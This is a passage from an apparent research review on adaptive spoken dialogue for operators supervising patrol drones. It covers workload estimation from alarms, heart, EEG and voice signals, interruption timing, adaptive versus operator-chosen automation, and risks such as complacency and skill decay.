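The system would have less to guess if it and the operator already shared names for the important places. If they spend 60 seconds of a half-hour patrol agreeing on names for three buildings, the time-pressure ratio for the patrol rises by only 0.03. If the names later prevent three of the four non-understandings during the alarms, the operator saves 36 seconds of rephrasing and the ratio for that period falls from 1.12 to 0.88. The operator spends 24 more seconds on dialogue overall, but less of it takes place during the emergency and more when there is time to spare.

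This benefit depends on both sides keeping to the agreed names. In an eye-tracking experiment by Metzing and Brennan (2003), listeners took longer to look at a familiar object when a partner who had always used one name for it switched to another. A system that teaches the operator "B213" on a quiet night should therefore still say "B213" during an intrusion. Switching to "the fuel depot" could slow the operator down when time is short, even though that name might seem more helpful.

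*Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009) summarises eight years of experiments in a simulated drone control station. Teams kept improving after each member had mastered their own job. Their shared knowledge of the task and the team tended to grow at first, but this didn't explain their improvement in skill as a team. New members or a long break hurt performance temporarily but led to better situation awareness and teamwork in the long run.

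A long history together can make a team less flexible. *Team coordination dynamics* found that when part of a task changed unexpectedly, mixed teams, whose members had not worked together for long, adapted better than intact teams. *Training adaptive teams* (2010), which used a simulated drone task, recommends deliberately disrupting teams during training to give them experience they can use in new situations. A drone operator's quiet periods might therefore be better spent on a variety of unusual orders than on repeating the same few names.

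These experiments studied people working with each other and did not test names shared by an operator and an interface. A direct test could give two groups of operators the same quiet patrol and then the same intrusion. During the patrol, one group would learn and use the system's names, while the other group's interface would do all the translation. Some intruders should head for buildings that neither group had mentioned, to separate the benefit of knowing particular names from the benefit of practice with the system.

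## How a system estimates the operator's load

An interface that makes the dialogue easier when the operator is busy has to detect those periods during the mission. It can use either events, such as alarms and commands, or signals from the operator's body and voice. NASA-TLX is unsuitable because the operator fills it in afterwards.

### Counting alarms and commands

Saget and colleagues planned to estimate the operator's load from events. They sorted SMAART's situations into four levels of load, each with a sign the software can detect.

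| Level | Situation | Sign | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine patrol | No commands to the drones | Watching |
| 2 | Patrol with an anomaly | At least one command in the last few minutes | Correcting the patrol and checking that the correction works |
| 3 | Alarm | One alarm in the last few minutes | Judging whether it is false |
| 4 | Intrusion | Several alarms in the last few minutes | Directing the pursuit while fewer drones patrol |

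At the second level, the software infers from a command that the operator has found a neglected patch of ground and sent drones there. It doesn't detect the patch itself, so if the operator hasn't noticed it, the level stays at routine patrol.

The interaction manager could store every event and check the list against these signs. Alternatively, it could keep a running score, in which each alarm or command adds points that fade with time. Saget and colleagues didn't specify the points, the rate of fading or the thresholds between levels, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the system keeps 80% of the score each minute and adds 3 points per alarm and 1 per command:

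new score = 0.8 × old score + 3 × alarms + 1 × commands

Level 2 starts at a score of 0.5, level 3 at 2.5 and level 4 at 6.

| Minute | Events | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One command | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | One alarm | 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 | 3 |
| 2 | Two alarms | 3.0 + 6 = 9.0 | 4 |
| 3 | None | 7.2 | 4 |
| 4 | None | 5.8 | 3 |

With no further events, the score takes until minute 15 to return to level 1. A plain count of alarms over the last five minutes would hold level 4 until minute 7 and then drop straight to level 1. The score comes down more gradually, but it can switch back and forth between levels. At minute 4, a single command would raise it to 6.8 and return it to level 4. Setting a lower threshold for leaving a level than for entering it would prevent this. For example, if the score had to fall below 4 to leave level 4, the system would stay at that level until minute 6.

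Events are easy to count and available immediately. The software registers an alarm before the operator has looked at it, so the workload score can rise before the operator's actual workload does.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures only task load, so it doesn't reflect differences between operators. Designers could set different thresholds for each operator, but they would need another measure of workload to choose those thresholds.

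The score also doesn't count effort that doesn't involve a command. If the operator in the example spends three minutes after the last two alarms studying the map to work out whether the same intruder caused both, the score falls from 9.0 to 4.6, even though this may be the hardest thinking of the mission.

Some commands result from the dialogue rather than the mission. If one alarm arrives and the operator has to give the same order four times because the system keeps asking for a rephrasing, the score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is level 4. Without the three repetitions, the score would be 4. If the interface responds to the higher level by asking fewer questions, the extra commands stop, the score falls and the questions start again. Repeating an order is real work for the operator, but counting it as mission load confuses the two kinds of load that the 2008 proposal tries to balance. Counting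 only the first version of each order would avoid the loop.

The fading is an assumption about how people recover from a busy spell. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Compared with when the swarm size hadn't changed from the previous clip, ratings tended to be the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. Workload therefore seemed to lag behind small changes. The lag disappeared for changes of eight drones or more, and Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large change makes people start afresh.

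A fading score lags most after large changes, so it may be least accurate just after an intrusion ends. The effects in the experiment were modest, though, and watching short clips is much simpler than supervising a mission.

### Heart, breathing and voice

Sensors on the operator could detect some of the load that can't be inferred from events. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) describes a system that estimates several kinds of load separately. Separate estimates are useful for dialogue because an operator who is listening to a radio call may still be able to read a message, and a single workload figure would not show which channel is free.

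SAHRTA uses a chest strap and a microphone to record heart rate, variation in heart rate, breathing, posture, background noise, and the speed, loudness and pitch of speech. For each signal, it calculates the average, the variance and two measures of the trend over the last 30 seconds. Separate neural networks use these figures to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech load every five seconds. The software combines these estimates into an overall score from 0 to 62 and uses thresholds to classify the score as underload, normal load or overload.

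Besides sensors, SAHRTA needs a model of the operator's tasks, which its designers built with IMPRINT Pro, a program for modelling human performance. The model assigns load values to activities, so the system has to know what the operator is doing. SAHRTA assumes that the person is working on whichever task last received a keystroke or joystick movement, and adds the task at the nearest workstation because people often do two at once. Heard and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the current task is harder in less predictable work. An operator studying a map with both hands still would be a problem for both SAHRTA and the event score.

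The task model may also supply a large part of the total. During overload without adaptation, the four components added up to about 22 points on average, but the overall score averaged 44. Much of the difference was presumably visual load, which SAHRTA used in its decisions even though participants wore no eye tracker.

### Brain signals

In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) used a more direct measure of workload in the Communications Scheduler, a wearable system that manages a soldier's radio messages. A cap of electrodes records electrical activity on the scalp (EEG), and a patch records heart activity. The software filters out blinks and muscle movements, measures the strength of the EEG in five frequency bands, and classifies workload as high or low.

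The classifier doesn't need a model of the soldier's tasks, but it must be trained on examples from each wearer. Before the trials, participants did an easy and a hard version of the work so the system could record the pattern for each. After this calibration, the classifier was right 70% to 95% of the time for people on the move. Its designers made the training tasks as similar as possible to the real ones, so these figures apply to people the classifier was trained on, doing work similar to the training tasks.

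### People and tasks the system hasn't seen

A control room with rotating shifts would be easier to equip if the estimator worked for a new operator straight away. In *ProtoGIB-Workload*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy an EEG system loses when it has no data from the person wearing it. Their method beat twelve others on three sets of recordings.

| People and conditions | Levels of load | Accuracy, familiar person | Accuracy, new person | Chance |
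|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 people resting or multitasking | 2 | 96% | 81% | 50% |
| 36 people resting or doing mental arithmetic | 2 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 8 air traffic controllers, from rest to an emergency | 5 | 82% | 29% | 20% |

The system did little better than guessing for the air traffic controllers, whose work is closest to supervising vehicles. This may be partly because it was trained on data from only seven other controllers. Zhang and colleagues also point out that brain connectivity varies so much between people that recordings of one person doing different tasks often resemble each other more than recordings of different people doing the same task. The first two results are better partly because telling rest from work is easier than telling a busy operator from an overloaded one.

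In *FOCUS* (Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues, 2026), eleven people did easy and hard versions of reasoning puzzles, arithmetic and a video game. A system identified the difficulty from ten seconds of EEG with about 75% accuracy for people whose data it hadn't trained on. This figure is optimistic, because the researchers tested the system on each new person at every stage of training and reported the best result. The system had also trained on all three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a new one. People had to inspect the recordings by eye to remove interference, which would be too slow for an operator's interface.

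Eye tracking has a similar problem. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) notes that accuracy dropped sharply among eye-tracking and physiological studies that report leave-one-out tests, in which researchers hold back part of the data for testing. In one such test, on data from 57 people, eye tracking alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in load.

*How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?* (2026) observes that researchers had tested voice measures within single tasks and data sets, but had not checked whether these measures carry over to other tasks or are equally reliable for every speaker. Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025), in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, did test a successor to SAHRTA's speech estimator on new people and a different kind of team. They used recordings of 30 people supervising a simulated aircraft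 and 18 people working beside a robot in a mock disaster.

The estimates barely correlated with the values they were supposed to match. The correlation was only 0.09 even for people in the training data, and 0.08 for new people. Training the estimator on one kind of team and testing it on the other gave correlations of 0.04 and 0.07.

However, some of the error may have come from the labels rather than the estimator. The labels came from a task model, IMPRINT Pro, which assumed that participants would answer each radio call at a set time. Some answered late, missed the call or talked to themselves at other times. When Fortune and colleagues kept only the moments when the task model and a voice detector agreed on whether someone was speaking, the typical error for new people fell from 330% of the average value to 25%. That selection favours the estimator, but the drop shows how much the result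 depends on the labels. A system trained to reproduce a task model's output learns to predict task load, even if its inputs are measurements of the operator's body.

### Why the measures disagree

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles in an inspection task for space station operations. They measured workload by asking participants about it and by giving them a secondary task to show how much capacity they had left. Overall, situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But only about 20% of participants showed a link between the two on both workload measures, while half showed it on only one and 30% on neither.

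One reason is that one workload measure captures the effort people notice, while the other captures the attention they have left. The two measures also gave different results for the drivers who talked to Gemini.

Operators also cope with demands in different ways. One may work harder and keep track of every vehicle, so workload rises but situation awareness doesn't fall. Another may stop following half the vehicles, so awareness falls while workload stays moderate. An interface that simplified its messages only when workload was high would help the first operator but not the second, who needs it more.

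Bodily signals vary with the task as well as the person. In *REVELIO* (2025), pupil size indicated load better than heart signals did in memory tests and games, but heart signals and eye movements were both better than pupil size in driving. Eye movements probably did better because they reflected how much the driver had to look around. Heart rate also rises when someone walks between workstations, and pupils respond to the brightness of the screen. A sensor that works in a memory test may therefore be a poor measure of an operator's load when supervising drones.

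Combining several measures can help if their errors differ, but averaging them can hide a useful disagreement. For example, an operator with few alarms but a high EEG reading may be thinking hard about one alarm or worrying about something else.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

In a false alarm, the system treats an operator with time to spare as overloaded. It may hold back messages the operator could have used, or take over clarifications that would have been good practice for the operator. In the Communications Scheduler trial, deferring low-priority messages under high load cut participants' scores on questions about those messages from 30% to 0%. A false alarm would risk the same loss without relieving any overload.

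If the system fails to detect that the operator is overloaded, it keeps asking questions the operator has no time to answer, such as the requests to rephrase in the earlier three-alarm example.

False alarms can outnumber correct warnings when the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 6 minutes in an hour, and the classifier is right 85% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. It detects 5.1 minutes of the overload, but also reports overload for 8.1 of the other 54 minutes, so only 39% of its warnings are correct. At 95% accuracy the figure is 68%, and at 70% it is 21%. Experiments with equal amounts of easy and hard work don't reveal this problem, because overload is usually rarer in real operation than in those experiments.

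Whether the interface should act on a 39% chance depends on the cost of each error. If a missed minute of overload costs k times as much as a minute of false alarm, the interface should simplify the dialogue when:

probability of overload > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If a missed overload and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and the interface should do nothing, but if a missed overload is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20% and the interface should act. The answer can differ between adaptations. Shortening a routine status report does little harm if the operator isn't overloaded, so a weak warning may justify it, whereas holding back news of another vehicle needs stronger evidence.

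Delay causes both kinds of error, because the system misses the start of the overload and keeps giving help after it has ended. SAHRTA acts only after three overload estimates in a row, to avoid switching back and forth. If an estimate changes only once half of its 30-second window contains the new, higher load, the third one arrives 25 to 30 seconds after the change, which is up to a fifth of a 150-second emergency. The three estimates also provide less confirmation than three independent estimates would, because neighbouring windows share 25 of their 30 seconds.

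Physiological signals also take time to respond to changes in load, so Fortune and colleagues used five-minute blocks in their supervision experiment. EEG reacts much faster, but if the system acts on every fluctuation, the operator has to keep working out what it is now doing. Heard and colleagues describe a "yo-yo effect", in which frequent switching raises workload. The Communications Scheduler avoided this by continuing to defer messages until workload had fallen and the soldier had caught up on those already deferred.

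Forecasting the operator's load could give the system more time to respond to changes. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, used recordings from 64 people supervising a simulated aircraft, with an eye tracker added to the other sensors. Their best forecasts of overall load one minute ahead correlated at 0.70 with the task model's values, compared with 0.54 for assuming that load would stay the same. At two minutes the figures were 0.58 and 0.40, and at four minutes they were 0.62 and 0.14.

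Oddly, load was easier to predict four minutes ahead than two. Giolando and Adams attribute the four-minute result partly to repeating patterns in the data. Every participant worked through 7.5-minute blocks of low, normal and high load in one of three fixed orders, so the software may have learned the experiment's schedule. When it used two minutes of history instead of four, the correlation for the four-minute forecast was only 0.33. Intruders in a real mission don't arrive on a fixed schedule, so a forecast might work better if it used events that indicate later work, such as a drone that will need a new battery in three minutes.

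### Detecting a missed event instead

For some purposes, the system doesn't need to estimate load. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used an eye tracker to check whether 25 military students had looked at important changes while they supervised three simulated drones protecting a convoy. The system showed a message or a flashing box only if a participant didn't look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds.

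Participants made better decisions with this help than without it, although 88% said they hadn't noticed the cues. The method relies on something a sensor can measure fairly directly, and it responds in seconds. However, the researchers had to discard two participants' results with the cues because the eye tracker wouldn't calibrate properly. A person can also look straight at an alarm without taking it in, and even an operator who has seen the alarm may not have time for a question about it.

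## How an interface adapts its messages and questions

Saget and colleagues use the interaction manager to act on the system's estimate of the operator's load.

### One message, five decisions

Suppose an operator is directing three drones after an intruder when drone 7, still on patrol and a four-minute flight from home, reports that its battery will last another ten minutes.

The system first determines whether the operator needs to know about an event. If a drone low on battery can fly home and a charged drone can replace it without an order, a log entry is enough. If the operator has to choose the replacement, the system must make sure the operator sees the message.

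The interface then schedules the message. Drone 7 must turn back within six minutes, and the operator might need one minute to choose a replacement, so the message can wait up to five minutes. After that, the interface has to send it, however busy the operator is.

The third decision is which sense to use. The operator's eyes are on the map, so a spoken message interferes less with following the chase, unless the operator is already listening to a radio call. The fourth is how much detail to include. "Replace drone 7 within a minute" is quicker to take in than a full report of its battery, position and route. But shortening a message too much can hide a mistake. For example, a bare "OK" doesn't show that the system has picked the wrong building. Even a short message should therefore name the vehicle and the place.

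If the operator answers "send another one" when two drones are equally close, the system can propose one of them or ask which the operator wants.

### Four ways to time an interruption

A badly timed message can spoil the work it interrupts. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, describe a simulator experiment in which air traffic control interrupted airline pilots during descent and approach. The pilots' procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when this happened. McFarlane and Latorella distinguish four ways to time an interruption:

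- immediate: the message appears at once, and the operator has to deal with it
- negotiated: the system signals that it has a message, and the operator chooses when to open it
- mediated: software judges when the operator can spare the attention, and holds the message until then
- scheduled: messages arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes

The interaction manager in the 2008 proposal is a mediator. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) tested a simple mediator against the other three methods. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times, in three different places, to be saved. The computer kept presenting a second task, matching coloured shapes, which covered the game while the game continued underneath. Each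 round lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 jumpers and 80 matching tasks. Participants were told that both tasks were equally important.

In the immediate version, each matching task appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed for 0.15 seconds, and participants pressed a key when they were ready. The scheduled version switched to the waiting tasks every 25 seconds. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen. With one jumper or none, it presented a matching task at once. With two jumpers, it waited until more than two tasks had built up, with three jumpers until more than four had, and with four or more jumpers until more than six had.

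| Result | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Most matching tasks completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Matching tasks completed soonest | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, unless small delays in handling an interruption matter. Such delays would matter for an intruder alarm but not for most battery reports.

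The mediated version is the most relevant to the 2008 proposal, and its result is discouraging. Participants saved significantly more jumpers with it than with scheduled interruptions, but not significantly more than with immediate ones. One reason may be that the game offered few quiet moments. A saved jumper stayed on the screen for 16.9 seconds, so if participants had saved all 59, there would have been between three and four on the screen on average. During a long busy spell, the mediator would also hold tasks until a seventh arrived and then present all seven while the participant was still busy. At an average of one new task every 3.4 seconds, the seventh would arrive after about 24 seconds.

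The comparison also favoured negotiation for a reason unrelated to timing, since only participants in the negotiated version could leave the matching tasks partway through and return to the game. In the other versions, participants had to finish every waiting task first. The scheduled version presented an average of about seven tasks at once, which may be why participants saved so few jumpers with it.

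A better mediator could look for gaps between steps instead of counting jumpers or alarms. People tend to resume work more easily when interrupted between two large steps than in the middle of one. In SMAART, a good time for a short message might be just after an operator has sent drones to an alarm and seen them turn the right way, even if several alarms are still active.

### Moving radio messages to text

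Dorneich and colleagues' Communications Scheduler used brain and heart signals to estimate when a soldier was busy. During busy periods, it sent low-priority radio messages as text to a handheld computer. High-priority messages still came by radio after a warning tone, which was louder during those periods. The experimenters, not the system, assigned each message's priority in advance.

Eight men without military experience tested it outdoors, each playing a platoon leader. While walking a familiar route, they kept separate running totals of the civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly soldiers reported to them, and ignored reports meant for other platoons. They also directed three squads. In random order, two would report that they were ready to give cover and one that it was ready to move, and the participant then had to send the right squad forward. Twice a minute, the handheld computer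 beeped and presented an arithmetic problem.

Participants heard an average of 3.8 messages a minute in the easy trials and 8.7 in the hard ones. The hard trials included a fifth task, which was to follow low-priority messages about the wider mission and answer three questions about them at the end. Each participant did an easy and a hard trial with the scheduler and one of each without it.

In the hard trials, the scheduler significantly improved counting (p = .02) and squad control (p = .01). The average time to respond to an arithmetic alert fell from 8.6 to 3.8 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the five participants whose data were not lost to a recording fault, correct answers about the wider mission fell from 30% to 0%. The deferred messages were on the handheld computer the whole time, but participants chose to ignore them.

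Instead of interrupting the soldier, the system left messages that the soldier had to remember to read. This may be acceptable for a message that will soon be out of date. But the low-priority messages in the trial included the status of various teams, and Dorneich and colleagues note that a real commander has to keep track of friendly units to avoid firing on them.

The experiment shows more about deferring messages than about measuring load. It did not test a version without sensors that always sent low-priority messages as text, which might have helped just as much in the hard trials. Such a version should do worse in quiet periods, when it would hold back messages that the soldier had time to hear. But the easy trials contained no low-priority messages, so they couldn't show this.

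Text is not always easier to ignore than sound. McFarlane and Latorella cite an experiment in which on-screen messages disrupted people entering data more than telephone calls did. People had to stop at once for the messages, but they could let the phone ring while they finished what they were doing. Control over when to respond may therefore have mattered more than whether the interruption was seen or heard. But some of the Navy personnel in Cummings' experiment became fixated on a chat window, even though they could have answered later.

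### Changing the channel or taking over the work

SAHRTA, the system that Heard and colleagues tested in 2020, could adapt by taking over tasks (autonomy) or by changing how the person and the system communicated (interaction).

Participants supervised a simulated aircraft from four separate workstations. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reset lights and gauges, balanced fuel tanks and changed radio frequencies on request. They could see at most two screens at once, so they had to walk between workstations.

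When autonomy was on, SAHRTA automated the tasks the person wasn't working on whenever it detected overload or predicted poor performance in the next minute. When interaction was on, it chose between visual and audible alerts according to which senses were free. It used a sound only if the person wasn't busy listening or speaking. Otherwise, it waited five seconds and, if the person was still busy, used only a visual alert. Under high load, participants could also change radio frequencies by speaking instead of using the mouse.

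For ten of the 18 participants, the interface did not adapt. The other eight had both kinds of adaptation for half of the session and only one kind for the other half, so just four people tried each kind alone.

| Result during overload | No adaptation | Autonomy | Interaction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Time to reply to a radio message | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |
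| Light and gauge faults corrected | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time with fuel tanks in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

All three kinds of adaptation gave better overall scores than none. The score is an average over the tasks the person was doing, so it covers fewer tasks when the system has taken some over. Autonomy's higher score (0.77, against 0.72 for interaction) therefore may not mean that it helped more. The comparison between interaction and no adaptation is fairer, because the person did the same tasks in both.

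It is less clear why both kinds together did worse than either alone. Participants may have found it harder to follow a system that changed in two ways at once, but the groups were so small that the difference could also be due to chance.

Participants also rated their workload during the session on a scale from 6 to 30. In the overload periods, the average was 18.7 without adaptation and 15.2 with it, a significant difference. The NASA-TLX scores at the end were almost identical, at 60.0 and 60.2, but a rating of the whole session may not reflect relief that lasts only a few minutes.

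The faster radio replies come with a large qualification. SAHRTA had no speech recognition. It detected that the participant was speaking and assumed that they had said the right radio and frequency, so nobody ever had to repeat or correct an order. If a real system misheard a fraction q of the orders and each failed attempt took as long as a successful one, then:

average reply time = 4.4 ÷ (1 − q)

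Speech would still be faster than the 9.8 seconds without adaptation unless more than about 55% of orders failed, so recognition errors that participants noticed probably would not have cancelled the gain. An unnoticed error would be worse, because it would leave the aircraft on the wrong frequency.

Much of the gain may also have come from not having to walk to the radio. Heard and colleagues describe the change as moving physical work onto the speech channel. An operator who supervises drones from one desk would gain less.

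### Whether help has to adapt

The sensors and rules in an adaptive system are worth having only if it does better than a system that gives everyone the same help at the same time. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared the two with 16 people supervising a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions.

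Participants identified targets from the drone, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and reported when a unit's symbol moved on the map. In one version they had no help. In a second, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the third, adaptive version, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four symbol changes.

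| Result | No help | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol changes noticed in second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly in second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed significantly more changes and reported significantly lower workload with adaptive help than with fixed help. The difference in situation questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues report a 54% improvement in noticing changes, but a rise from 42.9% to 57.8% is an improvement of about 35%.

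The advantage is hard to explain, because the adaptive and fixed versions nearly always gave the same help. Each participant did four missions with the adaptive version, for a total of 64. In 60 of them, including every high-load mission, the software took over at the same point as in the fixed version and stayed on until the end. Leaving out the participants who had gone without help did not change the results. Help that came only when needed can therefore hardly explain the difference.

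A 2013 experiment, also with several simulated drones, raises a similar doubt. The level of automation changed according to the operator's performance in one group and after set periods of time in the other. Performance didn't differ significantly between the groups, possibly because any change in automation makes people pay more attention for a while.

Neither experiment rules out a benefit from good timing, but the results are a reason to test adaptive dialogue more strictly, by giving some operators the same changes at times unrelated to their workload.

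### Who clarifies as the load changes

The main idea of the 2008 proposal is to change who resolves an ambiguous order as the workload changes, and none of these experiments varied that. McFarlane varied when interruptions arrived, Dorneich and colleagues moved messages from sound to text, and Parasuraman and colleagues automated part of mission control. Heard and colleagues came closer by changing how people gave orders, but their simulated speech recognition left no orders to clarify.

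More recent experiments have mostly adapted alerts. In 2026, Jei and colleagues alerted operators of three simulated drones to changes they hadn't looked at, and Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to decide when to call for help. The feeding robot that Banerjee and colleagues tested in 2024 is closest to the proposal because it asks fewer questions when the person is busy. But it treats every question as a burden, so it would never ask one to keep the person in practice, which is half of Saget and colleagues' argument.

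That half is harder to prove. Suppose an operator gives four ambiguous orders during a quiet patrol and four during an intrusion. With the earlier invented figures, the operator spends an average of 5.4 seconds on a proposed meaning and 8 seconds on an open question. A system that always proposes a meaning takes about 43 seconds in total. One that asks open questions during the patrol and proposes meanings during the intrusion takes about 54 seconds. Both take about 22 seconds during the intrusion, when time is short.

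The adaptive system therefore has to make up for those ten extra seconds with fewer ambiguous orders later, fewer mistaken approvals or better situation awareness. Comparing it only with a system that always asks would not show whether it does, because always proposing also works better than always asking when the operator is busy. The important comparison is with a system that is always as helpful as possible.

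### Switching back and forth

An adaptive interface can also cause the changes it responds to. Suppose an operator's time-pressure ratio is 1.0 with the fuller dialogue and 0.8 with a simpler one. If the system simplifies the dialogue whenever the ratio is above 0.9 and otherwise returns to the fuller version, it will keep switching between the two even if the mission doesn't change, because each switch moves the ratio back across the threshold. This is one way to produce the "yo-yo effect" that Heard and colleagues warn about.

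With a new estimate every five seconds, the dialogue could change every five seconds. SAHRTA's rule of waiting for three matching estimates would stretch each phase to about 15 seconds, but the cycle would continue. Separate thresholds for switching on and off can stop it if they are far enough apart:

switch-on threshold − switch-off threshold > relief from the simpler dialogue

In the example, the system could simplify the dialogue when the ratio rises above 0.9 and return to the fuller dialogue only when it falls below 0.6. At the ratio of 0.8, the system would then keep the simpler dialogue until the mission itself became easier.

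SAHRTA had a wide gap of this kind for workload. It automated tasks during overload and gave them back during underload, with normal load in between. But it also used a gap of only 0.15 for predicted performance, automating tasks if it fell below 0.70 and returning them if it rose above 0.85. Average performance during overload was 0.21 higher with autonomy than without it. A person at 0.66 who improved by that much would reach 0.87, and the system would hand the tasks back, perhaps too soon. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from small groups and partly different tasks.

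Making the dialogue easier lowers the workload measured by a sensor on the operator, but it doesn't make alarms rarer. This gives the simple event score planned for SMAART an advantage over such a sensor, provided that the score doesn't count repeated orders.

Switching too slowly is also a danger. Heard and colleagues point out that a system that reconsiders its level of automation only every five minutes could leave an operator overloaded for up to five minutes. They conclude that the right rate depends on the task and that finding it requires data from real use.

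The Communications Scheduler had a stricter rule for switching off. It began deferring messages as soon as it detected high workload, but it stopped only when workload was low and the soldier had both read all the deferred messages and clicked a button marked "Messages Read". Without this rule, a soldier might hear a radio message that made sense only after an earlier one, still unread on the handheld computer.

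The rule prevents rapid switching, but it depends on the soldier catching up on deferred messages. Participants in the hard trials ignored theirs. If they had continued to do so in a longer mission, the scheduler would have kept deferring new messages even after the work became easy. Reading a long backlog also adds dialogue at a time when another alarm could arrive. An interface for drones could replace the backlog with a short summary of what is still true, leaving out, for example, a battery warning about a drone that has already landed.

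### Letting the operator choose

In all of these switching rules, the system starts the change, but an interface can instead leave that choice to the operator. *What to Automate* (2013) calls this "adaptable automation", as opposed to adaptive automation, and the operator can change its level at any time, as with an aircraft autopilot. The company Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes a similar approach, the delegation interface, which lets operators assign tasks to the automation when they want to, much as a supervisor would to a subordinate.

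The main argument for letting the system choose when to simplify the dialogue is that an overloaded operator may not think to ask for help. The operator would have to notice the overload, remember to press a button and later remember to switch back. The time this takes is usually a smaller problem. If pressing the button takes 3 seconds and the simpler dialogue replaces a 12-second rephrasing with a 5.4-second proposal, the operator recovers the 3 seconds at the first ambiguous order.

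People may also be poor judges of what they can handle. In McFarlane's experiment, participants' ratings of their own skills and experience did not correlate strongly with how well they did.

One argument for letting the operator decide is that the operator knows things the system may miss. An operator who is studying the map in silence knows that this is a bad time for a question, but a system that counts commands may conclude that the operator is idle. Operators also don't need to work out why the interface has changed if they changed it themselves. Saget and colleagues stress that operators should be able to predict what a system will do and to direct it. If a mediator decides instead, someone has the added job of checking what it holds back.

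McFarlane's results give some support to letting operators choose when to be interrupted, since people saved more jumpers when they timed the interruptions themselves than when software did. However, the software used a crude rule, and only the negotiated version let people leave the matching tasks early.

Preferences varied widely. Of the 35 participants who gave a valid ranking, 17 preferred negotiated interruptions, 7 mediated, 6 immediate and 5 scheduled. Five ranked negotiated interruptions last. Participants tended to do better at the game with the methods they ranked higher, so they could tell which method suited them after trying all four, although they couldn't predict their general ability. An interface could therefore let operators try several settings in training and keep the one they work best with.

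In Saget and colleagues' account, the operator and the system can share the authority to select a mode, and may prefer different modes. An operator could set rules during a quiet period, for instance by telling the system to hold battery reports whenever there is more than one alarm. The system would then apply those rules during an intrusion, when the operator is too busy to think about settings, and the operator could still override them.

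The command "Do not disturb me for the next two minutes" works in a similar way. The operator decides when the quiet starts, and it ends automatically. The command still needs exceptions agreed in advance. For example, if drone 7 has to turn back before the two minutes are up, the interface should still alert the operator.

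## Keeping the operator involved when little is happening

A system that can work out what a busy operator means could also do so in quiet periods, but Saget and colleagues argue that it should leave more of this work to the operator at those times.

Suppose an operator on a quiet patrol sends a drone to "the tower", which the system's map lists as B213. The system could probably guess which building the operator means, but it asks anyway and uses the name B213 in its reply. Saget and colleagues expect four benefits from this kind of exchange. Describing the building maintains the operator's situation awareness. Settling the order together makes the operator feel part of a team with the system. The operator also learns the name B213, which gives them a common language for later exchanges. Finally, the operator and the system each get a more accurate idea of what the other can do.

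Saget and colleagues draw on automation research and treat a helpful interface as a kind of automation, which can work very well and still make the operator worse at their job. They want to counter three side effects: lost situation awareness, complacency and skill decay.

### Three side effects of automation

An operator who has only been acknowledging a system's decisions may misunderstand the situation when the system fails. In a 1995 experiment on automated navigation, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after an expert system failed. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

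*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) examined one possible cause, mind wandering, in 16 people supervising automation of varying reliability. Reliability made no difference to how much people's thoughts drifted, although the researchers had expected more drifting when the automation was more reliable. Mind wandering affected how engaged people were in the task. Making a system seem less capable may therefore not be enough to keep an operator's mind on the patrol.

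*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions. For some of them, the software caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

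Variation seems to have kept people checking, but no designer would make a system miss intruders to keep its operator alert. Making the system worse at interpreting orders is a milder version of the same idea.

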